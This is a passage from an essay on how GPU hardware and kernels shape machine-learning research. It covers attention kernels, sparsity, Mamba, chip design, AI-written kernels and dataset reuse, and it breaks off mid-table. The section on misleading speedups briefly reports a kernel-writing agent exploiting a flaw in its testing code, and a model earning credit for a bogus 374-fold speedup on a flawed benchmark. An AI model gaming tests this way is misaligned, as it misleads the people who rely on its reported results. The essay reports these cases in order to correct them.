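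However, the time needed for a complete AlphaFold prediction fell by only 6–9%. This operation probably accounted for only about a tenth of the running time, so its slow kernel had delayed users little. In a test with a small language model, by contrast, versions with modified attention ran out of memory when the compiler did not fuse the operation. A slow kernel matters most when the operation takes up most of the running time or memory.

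### Each new chip reopens the gap

A flexible tool can fall behind again when hardware changes. The table shows FlexAttention's speed as a percentage of that of the best hand-written FlashAttention kernel for the same chip. The forward pass computes a model's output, and the backward pass computes how to adjust its parameters.

| Nvidia chips | Version of FlexAttention | Speed relative to FlashAttention |
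|---|---|---|
| A100 | Original, 2024 | 90% forward, 85% backward |
| Hopper | Original, 2024 | About 80% |
| Hopper | Same approach, 2026 | About 60% |
| Hopper | New back end, 2026 | 95% forward |

FlexAttention improved between 2024 and 2026, but the hand-written kernel for Hopper chips improved faster. The gap was wider on Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips. Blackwell chips do matrix multiplication twice as fast as Hopper but are no faster at the exponentials in softmax, so a good kernel has to overlap the two precisely. FlexAttention's developers could not express this overlap in Triton. According to PyTorch, researchers usually try an idea in FlexAttention, find that it works, and then need an expert to rewrite it before they can use it at scale.

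Hand-written kernels have to change too. FlashAttention-3 does not run on Blackwell chips because Nvidia replaced the instructions it relied on. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that reaches 71% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed and is up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel.

FlexAttention's developers then worked with the FlashAttention team to use the new kernel as their template, which made FlexAttention 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as before. Colfax Research, a company that took part in the work, reports the 95% figure in the table. The new back end does not yet support some features of the old one, such as training adjustable numbers that a researcher adds to the attention scores, so those experiments still need the slower Triton version.

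### The case for standard operations

If every laboratory used its own form of attention, each would have to write its own kernel and rewrite it for every generation of chips. Suppose a good kernel takes 1,000 hours of expert work. If 1,000 laboratories share the work, each spends one hour, while a laboratory with a unique operation has to spend all 1,000 hours itself. A shared operation could therefore give better results for the same money than a slightly better one that only one laboratory uses.

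Shared kernels also spread improvements quickly. FlashAttention-4 was at first up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, but Nvidia has since added many of its techniques to the library, which now runs at a similar speed. People who use the library for standard attention can get the improvement by installing an update. Zadouri and colleagues also found that attention runs faster when the chip starts the longest jobs first. On an older chip, this increased speed by 4–14%, depending on the type of attention.

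Standard parts can also make unusual designs easier to build. The FlashAttention-4 code separates tasks such as scheduling and skipping masked blocks from the rest of the kernel, so new variants can reuse them. The programmers wrote it in a Python-based language, which cut the compile time for a forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5. They say that people with a few months' experience of GPU programming can now make useful additions. Standardisation does the most harm when it fixes a whole operation, as the old convolution kernels did, and much less when it provides parts people can recombine.

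### Does the 2019 diagnosis still hold?

Barham and Isard wanted compilers that could quickly produce adequate code for any operation and, after a longer search, code that runs close to the chip's top speed. Compilers can now largely do the first. With one extra line of code, PyTorch's compiler turns most tensor programs into reasonable kernels, so researchers no longer have to choose between writing a kernel by hand and running a long chain of separate operations.

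Compilers have made less progress towards top speed. A few specialists still write the best attention kernels, and the PyTorch team says a general-purpose compiler can't easily discover the techniques that Blackwell chips require. PyTorch's compiler still treats matrix multiplication as a special case, much as its predecessors did in 2019. AI systems that write kernels could reduce the need for specialists.

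The stand-off between languages and back ends has eased where people had a reason to work on both at once. For example, the FlexAttention and FlashAttention teams jointly designed the connection between their programs. Support is also spreading beyond Nvidia's chips. PyTorch has adapted FlexAttention to Intel GPUs, and *AttentionEngine* (2025) generates attention kernels for an AMD chip as well as for Nvidia's. *AttentionEngine* also has templates for recurrent forms of attention, which process a text in sequence and differ more from the standard formula than ALiBi does.

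Most of this effort has gone into attention, because so many people use it. With a few lines of Python, a researcher can now change how a transformer scores pairs of tokens and keep most of the speed. Someone who replaces attention with something like capsule routing gets whatever code the general compiler produces, and the result will be compared with an operation that specialists have rewritten for each new generation of chips.

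## Chips built for matrix multiplication and the methods that fit them

Better compilers can close only part of this gap, because accelerators do some kinds of arithmetic much faster than others. Researchers have therefore redesigned several methods to use more matrix multiplication or to read memory in larger pieces.

### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. A recent high-end GPU can do roughly 1,000 trillion calculations and move roughly 3 trillion bytes each second, so a program needs to do about 333 calculations per byte to keep it fully busy. A program that does fewer is memory-bound, which means the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

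Multiplying two square matrices of width *n* takes about 2*n*³ calculations, because each of the *n*² results is a sum of *n* products. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, so it moves 6*n*² bytes, and the arithmetic intensity is

2*n*³ / 6*n*² = *n*/3

Multiplying matrices 4,096 wide takes about 1,365 calculations per byte, so the multiplication can run near full speed. The ratio grows with the size of the matrices because the chip uses each number in an *n*-wide matrix *n* times after fetching it.

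A program that replaces every negative number in one of these matrices with zero reads two bytes, does one calculation and writes two bytes for each number, an intensity of 0.25. At that intensity, the chip reaches less than 0.1% of its peak speed. The matrix multiplication involves 8,192 times as many calculations as this step but takes only about six times as long.

Matrix multiplication can also be memory-bound. When a language model writes text for a single user, it multiplies each matrix of parameters by one column of numbers, so the chip uses each parameter only once per token. When the chip serves hundreds of users together, it does more computation per byte read from memory, because it can use each parameter for all of them.

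GPUs also have circuits called tensor cores that are specialized for matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's H100 chip, tensor cores can do about 989 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A program that cannot use the tensor cores is limited to about a sixteenth of the chip's top speed, even if it never waits for data.

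### Skipping the zeros

Developers can often prune a trained network, setting many of its parameters to zero, without much harm. Unstructured pruning removes the least useful parameters wherever they are, while structured pruning leaves the zeros in a regular pattern. Skipping the zeros reduces the amount of computation, but on an H100, a program that does this without the tensor cores has to skip about 94% of the calculations just to match the speed of the tensor cores doing all of them.

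Language models cannot lose that many parameters without getting much worse at predicting text. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, compare pruned models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One pruning method raised the perplexity of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters from 5.47 to 6.88 at 50% zeros and to 68.8 at 70%. At around 50% zeros, no earlier GPU kernel was faster than ordinary multiplication of the full matrix. One difficulty is that the positions of the remaining numbers can take up as much memory as the numbers themselves.

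Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have supported one regular pattern, 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The tensor cores can skip the zeros and in theory run twice as fast. The pattern makes pruning more harmful, because the two largest of four parameters may not be the ones that matter for the model's output. In the same Llama model, removing half the parameters in a 2:4 pattern raised the perplexity to 11.3.

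Measured speedups also vary widely. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) tested 2:4 sparsity on a transformer for images, and *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) tested it on layers from language models. *SlideSparse* (2026) rewrites milder sparsity patterns in the 2:4 format so that tensor cores can use them. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) ran a language model with unstructured sparsity on a CPU.

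| Test | Chip | Multiplications left | Speed relative to no pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4, image transformer (*Mind the Approximation*) | A100 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 2:4, image transformer (*Mind the Approximation*) | H100 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2:4, 8-bit language-model layers (Qin) | H100 | 50% | 1.42 |
| Six of eight kept, 64 tokens at once (*SlideSparse*) | A100 | 75% | 0.81 |
| Six of eight kept, 4,096 tokens at once (*SlideSparse*) | A100 | 75% | 1.31 |
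| Unstructured, language model (*Leave it to the Specialist*) | CPU | 10% | About 4 |

Halving the multiplications made the image transformer run at half speed on the H100, probably because Nvidia tuned its software for the larger layers of language models. The kernel also affects speed for other patterns. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) removes whole blocks of parameters. Its custom kernel ran one layer at 1.49 times the ordinary speed with blocks of 16 by 16 and 2.33 times with blocks of 64 by 64, while PyTorch's standard kernel for such blocks was slower than ordinary multiplication at every size.

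In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels would remove the disadvantage of unstructured pruning. About six years later, Lu and colleagues produced the first kernel that is faster than ordinary matrix multiplication at around 50% zeros on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Their kernel packs the irregular matrix into the 2:4 format. About 18% of the remaining parameters don't fit the pattern, so the kernel stores them in empty slots elsewhere and moves them back during the calculation, and fewer than 1% need separate treatment.

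Hardware support has not made 2:4 sparsity popular. Nvidia has kept it in every generation, but vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, dropped it in 2026 because few people used it. Qin offers a good reason for the low use, which is that developers can also speed up a model by quantizing it (storing its numbers with fewer bits). On an H100, 16-bit layers with 2:4 sparsity ran at 74% of the speed of ordinary 8-bit layers, and their errors were at least five times as large.

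Sparsity was useful only when the chip did not support a lower precision. In that case, a retrained 2:4 sparse model in 8-bit form processed prompts 27% faster than the ordinary 8-bit model, with similar scores on a test of school mathematics. So a method can have dedicated circuits in every new GPU and still be less useful than an alternative such as lower precision.

### How Mamba came to use tensor cores

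State-space models are a rival to the transformer. They read a text in order and keep a summary of fixed size, called the state, instead of looking back at every earlier token. The number of calculations therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in attention it grows with the square of the length. A simplified version, for token number *t*, is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

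Here x is the input, h is the state and y is the output. The value of a controls how much of the old state remains, B controls how the input enters the state, and C controls how the state affects the output.

In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao computed the model's states with a parallel scan, which combines many steps of the sequence at once. The scan was limited by memory bandwidth, so they wrote a fused kernel that keeps the states in the chip's fast memory. This made the scan much faster, but it still didn't use the tensor cores.

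Each component of Mamba's state could fade at a different rate. For Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, made the components fade together, so that a became a single number. The effect of the first token on the third output is then

(C₃ · B₁) × a₃a₂ × x₁

The product C₃ · B₁ is a score for a pair of tokens, like the product of a query and a key in attention. One matrix multiplication can compute the scores for many pairs, and the chip then scales each score by the fading factors. Doing this for the whole text would make the amount of computation grow with the square of the text's length, as it does in attention. Mamba-2 therefore splits the text into short chunks, uses matrix multiplication within each chunk, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next.

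The number of calculations grows at the same rate in both versions, but Mamba-2's algorithm ran two to eight times as fast. Mamba-2 is slightly less expressive for a given state size, but Dao and Gu could make the state at least eight times larger with little slowdown. With about 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 averaged 60.2% on a set of language tests, compared with 59.9% for the original.

Dao and Gu changed Mamba to use the software and training techniques built for transformers, which they describe as a major obstacle to new designs. For example, when several GPUs share a layer of the original Mamba, they have to combine their results twice, but in Mamba-2 they do so only once, as in a transformer layer. Developers including Nvidia have since built large models that mix attention with layers similar to Mamba's.

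Mamba-2 was designed for fast training, but it leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused when it generates text. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mamba-3* that a Mamba model then does about 2.5 calculations per byte of data moved, while an H100 needs about 295 to reach full capacity. One version of Mamba-3 feeds in four inputs together, so it does more calculations each time it fetches the state. According to the paper's formulas, this takes about 3.4 times as many calculations, yet the time for one step rose only from 0.156 to 0.179 milliseconds. Average accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters rose from 56.4% to 57.6%, though training can take up to twice as long.

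Lahoti and colleagues also think the Mamba-2 redesign gave up more than Dao and Gu's results suggest, because Mamba-2 does worse than the original Mamba when both use the same resources for generation. Mamba-2 also fails to learn parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A one-layer LSTM can learn it, and so can Mamba-3, using a rotation technique borrowed from transformers that adds little to the running time.

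### Attention in blocks

Much of the computation in attention goes to pairs of tokens that have little to do with each other. Many methods skip most of these pairs, but Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Native Sparse Attention* that this often saves far less time than the reduction in calculations would suggest. GPUs read scattered tokens from memory more slowly than tokens stored side by side. Many models also have several copies of attention, called heads, that share stored keys and values. If the heads pick different tokens, the chip has to fetch the keys and values for every token that any of them picked.

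The researchers, most of them at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, designed their method around these limits. Heads that share keys and values must choose the same blocks of neighbouring tokens. For each new token, the model reads a summary for every 16 earlier tokens, the full contents of 16 selected blocks of 64 tokens, and the latest 512 tokens. With 65,536 earlier tokens, this comes to about

4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632

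entries instead of 65,536. Memory traffic falls by a factor of 11.6, which is also the speedup that Yuan and colleagues expect when the model generates text. They did time the calculations used in training. At this length on A100 GPUs, their kernel was 9 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass, with both kernels written in Triton.

The method did not seem to reduce quality. Yuan and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models, and the one with sparse attention beat the one with full attention on seven of nine general benchmarks. They had noticed that neighbouring tokens often receive similar amounts of attention, so blocks may suit both language and GPUs.

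Yuan and colleagues called blocks "crucial" for efficiency on modern GPUs, but later work suggests that good kernels can be efficient without them. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026), each head chooses individual tokens. When the heads used one token in a hundred, attention ran up to 4.17 times as fast as FlashInfer, a leading kernel for full attention, including the time spent choosing tokens. When heads shared keys and values, the speedup was 2.81 times.

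DeepSeek has also adopted finer selection. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 of the 41 global attention layers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash use a small "indexer" to pick up to 512 entries, while the other 20 read a heavily compressed version of the text. As with unstructured pruning, the available kernels caused some of the limits that had seemed to come from the chip.

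### Chips designed around current models

Researchers adapt their methods to the available chips, and manufacturers design chips for the most popular methods. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes commercial sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) points out that machine-learning methods can change within weeks or months. Someone who starts designing a chip today therefore has to guess what people will run about five years from now.

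New chips have tended to strengthen the advantage of methods that already suited the hardware. After developers found that neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, Nvidia added 8-bit and then 4-bit floating-point arithmetic to its tensor cores. Google designed its first TPU together with its TensorFlow software, and the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as the CPUs and GPUs of the time. The start-up Etched went furthest in 2024, when it announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers.

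Yazdanbakhsh worries that such designs could sideline methods that might prove better in the long run, and gives text diffusion as an example. A text-diffusion model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. But most of these models use transformers, so they suit the same chips. Methods with irregular memory access or little matrix multiplication are at greater risk.

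A few rival methods do have their own hardware. *LowRank-SSM* (2026) describes a design with a dedicated unit for Mamba-2's state update, which processes 64 state elements per clock cycle. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so nobody had to pay for a new chip. However, FPGAs are slow and difficult to program, and the design appeared only after Mamba-2 had become well known on GPUs.

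### Should chips be more general?

In October 2025, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argued for more flexible accelerators on SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today. They say researchers try to express every problem as a series of matrix multiplications because this lets them use decades of existing optimised software. But nobody has shown that all aspects of intelligence can be expressed efficiently in this way.

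They also argue that a better algorithm can speed up a program as much as decades of better chips. Hardware became about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020. The k-d tree, which organises points so that a program can find the nearest ones without checking them all, gave a similar speedup for that one problem. An equally good idea for AI could look slow on an accelerator built for dense arithmetic.

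Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would keep the matrix units and add more programmable parts around them. Nvidia did something similar when it made its graphics chips flexible enough for scientific computing, which later allowed researchers to train neural networks on them. YouTube's video chip is another model, since its designers fixed in hardware only the computationally demanding steps that rarely change. The two engineers propose that a chip is too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches as they emerge. To be useful, this test needs a minimum speed, because a GPU can run almost any program if the user will accept a small fraction of its top speed.

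Their post also presents the opposing case, drawing on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". In their summary, the methods that scale best with computing power inevitably win, so deep learning owes its position to its results, not luck. A common platform also lets gains build on one another, as shared kernels do, and ideas compete on more equal terms when all researchers have the same hardware.

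Methods compete on equal terms only if they suit the hardware. Mamba's original scan took two to eight times as long as its replacement for a similar amount of arithmetic, so a comparison of running times would have penalised it for fitting the GPU poorly. A method that scales well on today's chips may not scale best on different ones. The case for specialisation is stronger if researchers can usually adapt good ideas to the hardware with little effort or loss of quality. Mamba-2 and DeepSeek's block attention both support this, although the loss of quality under 2:4 pruning shows that adaptation does not always work so well.

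To test the two views, researchers could compare methods by number of calculations as well as by running time. If an irregular method improves faster than a transformer as both get more calculations, but loses when both get the same number of GPU hours, that would be evidence that the chip is limiting it. If the transformer still wins by number of calculations, as it did in the comparison with LSTMs, a different chip is less likely to change the result. Counting calculations is not entirely neutral, because it leaves out the time and energy that any chip needs to move data. A better test would simulate a suitable chip for each method, with the same area and power.

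Manufacturers could also measure how much matrix speed a chip would lose if they added flexible parts. A 5% loss might be acceptable if irregular methods ran ten times as fast, while a 50% loss would make every large training run far more expensive. Even a slightly slower chip would be hard to sell to customers who run only transformers, since most of the benefit would go to people developing alternatives.

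New chip features provide a further test, because researchers can see whether the methods they help gain lasting users. After Nvidia added support for 2:4 sparsity, researchers kept building new systems on it, but few people who ran language models adopted it. Nvidia also added circuits for lower-precision arithmetic, which became standard. Since Nvidia supported both, the difference probably came from how well they worked.

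## Whether AI-written code makes unusual methods cheaper to try

A new chip takes years to design, but some software that used to take specialists weeks to write now takes AI systems hours. This could weaken one part of lock-in. If a laboratory could get a kernel for an unusual operation for a few dollars, it would no longer need a large community to share the cost. It could test a method like capsule routing at a reasonable speed without waiting for a framework to support it.

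The hope that AI-written code will make unusual methods easier to try depends on how well AI writes kinds of code that few people have written before. If AI only makes standard attention faster, it helps the research direction that already leads.

### How an agent writes a kernel

A kernel-writing agent is a language model that writes a kernel, then compiles it, checks its output against a slow but trusted version, times it and revises the code in a loop. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one of the strongest systems, which they built at Amazon. It starts each problem from a definition in PyTorch. One copy of Claude Opus 5.5 picks an earlier kernel and suggests a change, and another copy makes the change and times the result on an Nvidia B200 chip. Programs outside the model check the output, and the system archives every correct kernel, even slow ones.

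Some slow kernels led to faster ones. On one problem, the system rewrote the attention step of a kernel that ran 9.71 times as fast as the baseline, and the speed fell to 1.52 times. Two attempts later, a kernel with the new design reached 13.97 times, and its descendants reached 27.36 times. The best kernel without the rewrite in its ancestry reached 24.87 times.

The 235 problems come from SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's public benchmark of operations from 124 real models, and the system wrote a correct kernel for each. On the 209 problems that count towards three public rankings, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline, and in November 2026 it led all three rankings. This took more than a thousand agents running at once, but the first 2% of the kernels they tested produced 81% of the total improvement in score, so finding a decent kernel takes far fewer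 attempts than finding the best one.

In *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the older Claude Opus 4.6, used about 1.45 million tokens for each operation it got right, or about $2 at the study's average price. The kernels ran at only 78% of the speed of the existing ones on average, but that may be fast enough for someone who just wants to try an idea.

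The best models can also write faster kernels than human specialists. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks for Nvidia chips. A score of 1 meant matching the speed of an earlier model's first correct kernel. Experts' kernels scored 2.33. Without help, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.68 and the other four models scored between 1.16 and 1.38. All five did better with written hints about the experts' designs, and GPT-6 Astra rose to 3.33.

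One of the hints concerned Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Muon changes a wide matrix X in five steps, each of the form

Xₖ₊₁ = PₖXₖ

where P is a smaller square matrix calculated from X. The obvious program does ten multiplications that involve the wide matrix. The hint was to combine several steps before applying them, for example as (P₁P₀)X₀, which reduces the ten to four. Nobody has written hints like this for a new method, so its inventor has to supply them or hope that the model finds the shortcut.

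A new operation also has no expert kernel for an agent to measure. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 10% average gain over strong existing kernels on Nvidia chips and first place in rankings for three of Huawei's Ascend chips. On Nvidia chips, the agents could normally run, time and disassemble the existing kernel while designing a replacement, but they could not read its source code.

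### Why reported speedups can mislead

The choice of baseline can change a reported speedup severalfold. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) had an agent tune a kernel for GELU, a common function in neural networks. The result was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the reasonable program from which the search started. Chen also cites the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from Sakana AI whose agent exploited a flaw in the testing code. Its reported speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times once the cheating was removed.

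In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks. The standard test ran PyTorch without the tensor cores, which a user can switch on with one line of code. It also used only positive numbers as inputs, so on a function that turns negative numbers into zero, GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged and got credit for a 374-fold speedup. After Zhang and colleagues corrected both problems, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The model had no chance to test and revise its code. Agents that can do so may do better, but their speedups also need to be measured against a fair baseline.

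For an unusual operation, the only baseline may be the researcher's own slow program. A tenfold speedup over that program doesn't show whether the new kernel is as well tuned as the kernels of rival methods. SOL-ExecBench offers a partial solution by estimating how long a perfect kernel would take on the chip. If the baseline takes time b, the perfect kernel s and the new kernel k, the score is

(b − s) / ((k − s) + (b − s))

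With a baseline of 10 milliseconds, a limit of 2 and a new kernel that takes 4, the score is 8/(2 + 8), or 0.8. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. The limit applies only to the calculation as written, and Li and colleagues found that some Muon kernels ran faster than the limit because they used the algebraic shortcut.

A faster kernel may also do little to speed up the whole model. In *FastKernels* (2026), agents made individual kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast, but complete models became at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in real models without changes.

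Coding errors are a particular danger for new methods. Qu and colleagues point out that a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. One of their early kernels passed all the official tests but failed on other input sizes, because its rounding errors grew with the length of a sum. Users will suspect the code if a popular model suddenly performs badly, but if a new method does, they may blame the method.

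### Less common operations

Some evidence suggests that AI helps most where people have done the least tuning. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for Arm processors and compared them with existing ones. The less an existing kernel had improved on the speed of simple code, the better the agents' kernels tended to do against it. For one operation, the existing kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as simple code, and the agents' kernels were typically six times as fast as the existing one. Where experts had achieved a 25-fold speedup or more, the agents' kernels reached only 57–69% of the speed of the experts' kernels. If this pattern holds for neglected methods, AI-written kernels would narrow the gap between those methods and the leading ones.

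The Amazon system's result on Mamba-2 suggests the same. The system's kernel for Mamba-2's scan was about 30 times as fast as the PyTorch baseline, compared with an average of 3.6 times for the benchmark's other multi-step operations. But Mamba-2's developers had already published their own fast code, and the test did not compare the system's kernel with it.

Coding agents are less reliable on specialised operations than on standard ones. Zang and colleagues compared 110 standard PyTorch operations with 50 from vLLM, a program for running language models. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 92% of the standard operations and 68% of the specialised ones. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50 specialised operations and 5 of the 110 standard ones. When agents succeeded, they usually gained more speed on the specialised operations.

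All of these operations were already public, so the models may have seen code for them in training. A better test would pair operations invented after training ended with familiar ones that need a similar amount of computation. Researchers could then measure how much money and human help an agent needs to reach the same fraction of the chip's limit on each.

### Does popular code get better code?

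AI could also strengthen the leading direction. Models learn to program from public code, and there is far more of it for popular chips and frameworks. If models write better code for these chips and frameworks, more people will choose them and publish more code for the next models to learn from.

Experiments on Google's TPUs provide some evidence that much of a model's disadvantage with a rare programming language is missing knowledge, which documentation can supply. In *JAXBench*, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, to write TPU kernels in Pallas, a language they say is orders of magnitude rarer in training data than Nvidia's CUDA. Only 5.8% of its attempts were correct. Adding a selection of TPU documentation and example code raised this to 37.3%, and the model then solved 48 of the 50 problems at least once. The problems included operations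 from Mamba-2 and AlphaFold that had no expert Pallas kernel. *KernelCraft*, as *Contour* (2026) describes it, also found that agents with a chip's manual and a simulator can sometimes write competitive kernels for unfamiliar accelerators.

Zang and colleagues tested the same 110 standard operations on chips from several makers, using one programming language. Huang and colleagues compared Arm's established vector instructions with SME2, a newer set that works on small blocks of a matrix at once.

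| Agent or model | Measure | Familiar target | Less familiar target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Correct kernels | 92% (Nvidia) | 83–96% (five other platforms) |
| AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 | Correct kernels | 87% (Nvidia) | 25% (Iluvatar CoreX) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Speed relative to experts | 44% (older Arm vectors) | 56% (SME2) |
| GLM-5.3 | Speed relative to experts | 46% (older Arm vectors) | 21% (SME2) |

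The strongest models in the table lost little or nothing on average, but Claude Code used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia's, and on one of them the kernels it wrote ran at 18% of the speed of the existing ones. Not all the failures were due to unfamiliarity. On the Iluvatar chip, at least 10 of the 110 operations needed features or number formats that the software did not support. A chip with few users tends to have both less public code and worse compilers, so comparing chips cannot separate the effects of the two.

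An experiment on a single Apple M4 chip comes closer. Huang and colleagues varied which processor instructions an agent could use. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-luna, one of the weaker models they tested. With only the oldest set, called Neon, its kernels reached 14.1% of the speed of experts' SME2 kernels. With all the new instructions available as well, they reached 8.5%, and none of the final kernels used the matrix blocks. In a related test, giving the agent Arm's documentation made its kernels faster, but mainly because the agent went back to Neon more often.

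The agent was right to prefer Neon given its skills, but the experts' kernels show that the newer instructions could be about seven times as fast. Anyone who judged the two instruction sets by this agent's results would pick the wrong one, as newcomers do in Arthur's table of payoffs. Claude Opus 4.8 used the matrix blocks in 15 of 18 final kernels and came within 6% of the experts' speed on one matrix multiplication, so better models may remove much of this bias, though each new instruction set could bring it back for a while.

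Some groups are trying to fill the gaps in the training data. *AscendCraft* (2026) reports that there are far fewer public kernels for neural processing units, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, than for GPUs, and generates Ascend code through a simpler intermediate language. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) supplies tested kernels for AMD chips, since most existing data and tools are for Nvidia's. Large companies have a reason to pay for such work, but a small research direction may have nobody to do it.

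The agents in these experiments were told which language to use, so the results don't show what an agent would choose if a researcher asked only for a working model. An agent that picked the most popular library by default could steer users towards standard methods even if it wrote equally good code for the alternatives.

### Moving whole programs

Switching to another framework or programming language can mean rewriting far more than a few kernels. AI may make this easier too, at least when the new program should behave like the old one. Agents can run both on the same inputs, find where the outputs differ and fix the new program.

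Tschand and colleagues did something similar on a small scale to build their benchmark. They asked Gemini to translate 33 short PyTorch programs into JAX and ran both versions on the same inputs. If the results differed, they had the program translated again or repaired it by hand.

A complete training system has many more parts that can go wrong than these short programs have. But a laboratory that moves an existing model to another framework can check the result in the same way.

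When a method is new, there is less to check its code against. Its inventor can write a slow version in ordinary PyTorch, and an agent can check that a fast kernel gives the same numbers. But the inventor has no earlier program to compare with the slow version, either to confirm that it implements the idea correctly or to see how accurate the trained model should be. If the model does badly, the inventor still has to work out whether the cause is the idea, the code or the tuning.

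### What better code cannot replace

If an operation cannot use a chip's tensor cores, even a perfect kernel will not bring it near the chip's top speed. The researcher then has to reformulate the method, as Dao and Gu did for Mamba-2, or wait for a different chip.

Agents also need chips to test their code. Qu and colleagues found that the rate of reliable measurements seemed to limit their search more than the number of agents did. After they stopped agents from holding a GPU while compiling and made several smaller improvements, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. A group working on a rare or experimental chip may have only a few to share among its agents.

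A lack of data can be another obstacle. Neural translation could reuse the parallel texts that researchers had collected for statistical systems, but a method that learns from a new kind of measurement may need years of fieldwork or laboratory work to produce its training data. Someone still has to take those measurements, even if an agent writes the software to process them.

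## What publication records show about datasets, benchmarks and concentration

New data can take years to collect, so researchers often reuse datasets that others have built. Publication records show how common this is across whole fields and over many years, but they have no control group, so they cannot show how a neglected dataset or method would have done with more attention.

### A few datasets for each task

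*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured dataset reuse with Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to tasks and datasets. The main sample contained 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task, the researchers calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

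To find the coefficient, add up the differences between every pair of datasets, then divide by the total number of uses times one less than the number of datasets. If four datasets have 7, 1, 1 and 1 uses, the result is

(6 + 6 + 6) / (3 × 10) = 0.6

The median task in 2020 also had this value. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. This is a little less than the difference between the split above and a split of 5, 3, 1 and 1, which scores 0.47. For language tasks, the coefficient rose more slowly, and in some versions of the analysis the trend changed direction.

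Papers concentrated on a few datasets even though there was no shortage of them. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, yet papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks about 58% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on datasets designed for that task. Datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

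Concentration like this has several possible causes, and each would lead researchers to behave differently when circumstances change. The popular datasets may be the best ones, in which case researchers would move when a better option appears. Researchers may also settle on a dataset because they need a common test and any reasonable choice would do. They would then move together once the old one stops being useful. Or the field may be locked in, with everyone staying on a worse dataset because reviewers expect to see it, even when independent evidence favours another.

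Koch and colleagues see good reasons for some concentration. A community has to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful, and only a few institutions can afford very large datasets or have access to medical records and driving logs. But popularity did not guarantee quality. Koch and colleagues list eight datasets for face recognition, and the owners had recently withdrawn two of them, one over serious ethical violations.

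The Gini coefficient can also rise when researchers get more choice. Suppose four datasets have ten uses each, which gives a coefficient of 0. If six new datasets then get one use each, the coefficient rises to 216/(9 × 46), or 0.52, although the four old datasets are still equally popular. In most tasks, researchers were creating datasets that few people adopted, so this may account for part of the increase.

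Research on models for satellite images and other geographic data shows that the Gini coefficient can be misleading. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 152 papers in this area used 401 benchmarks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51, not far below that of the median task in the earlier study. But the three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of the evaluations, and most of the others appeared in one or two papers. Many of these models are hard to compare because too few of them were tested on the same benchmarks.

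### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

A benchmark often combines several tasks and ranks methods by their average score. Here are invented scores for three methods:

| Method | Text | Search | Images | Average | Average without images | Average without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
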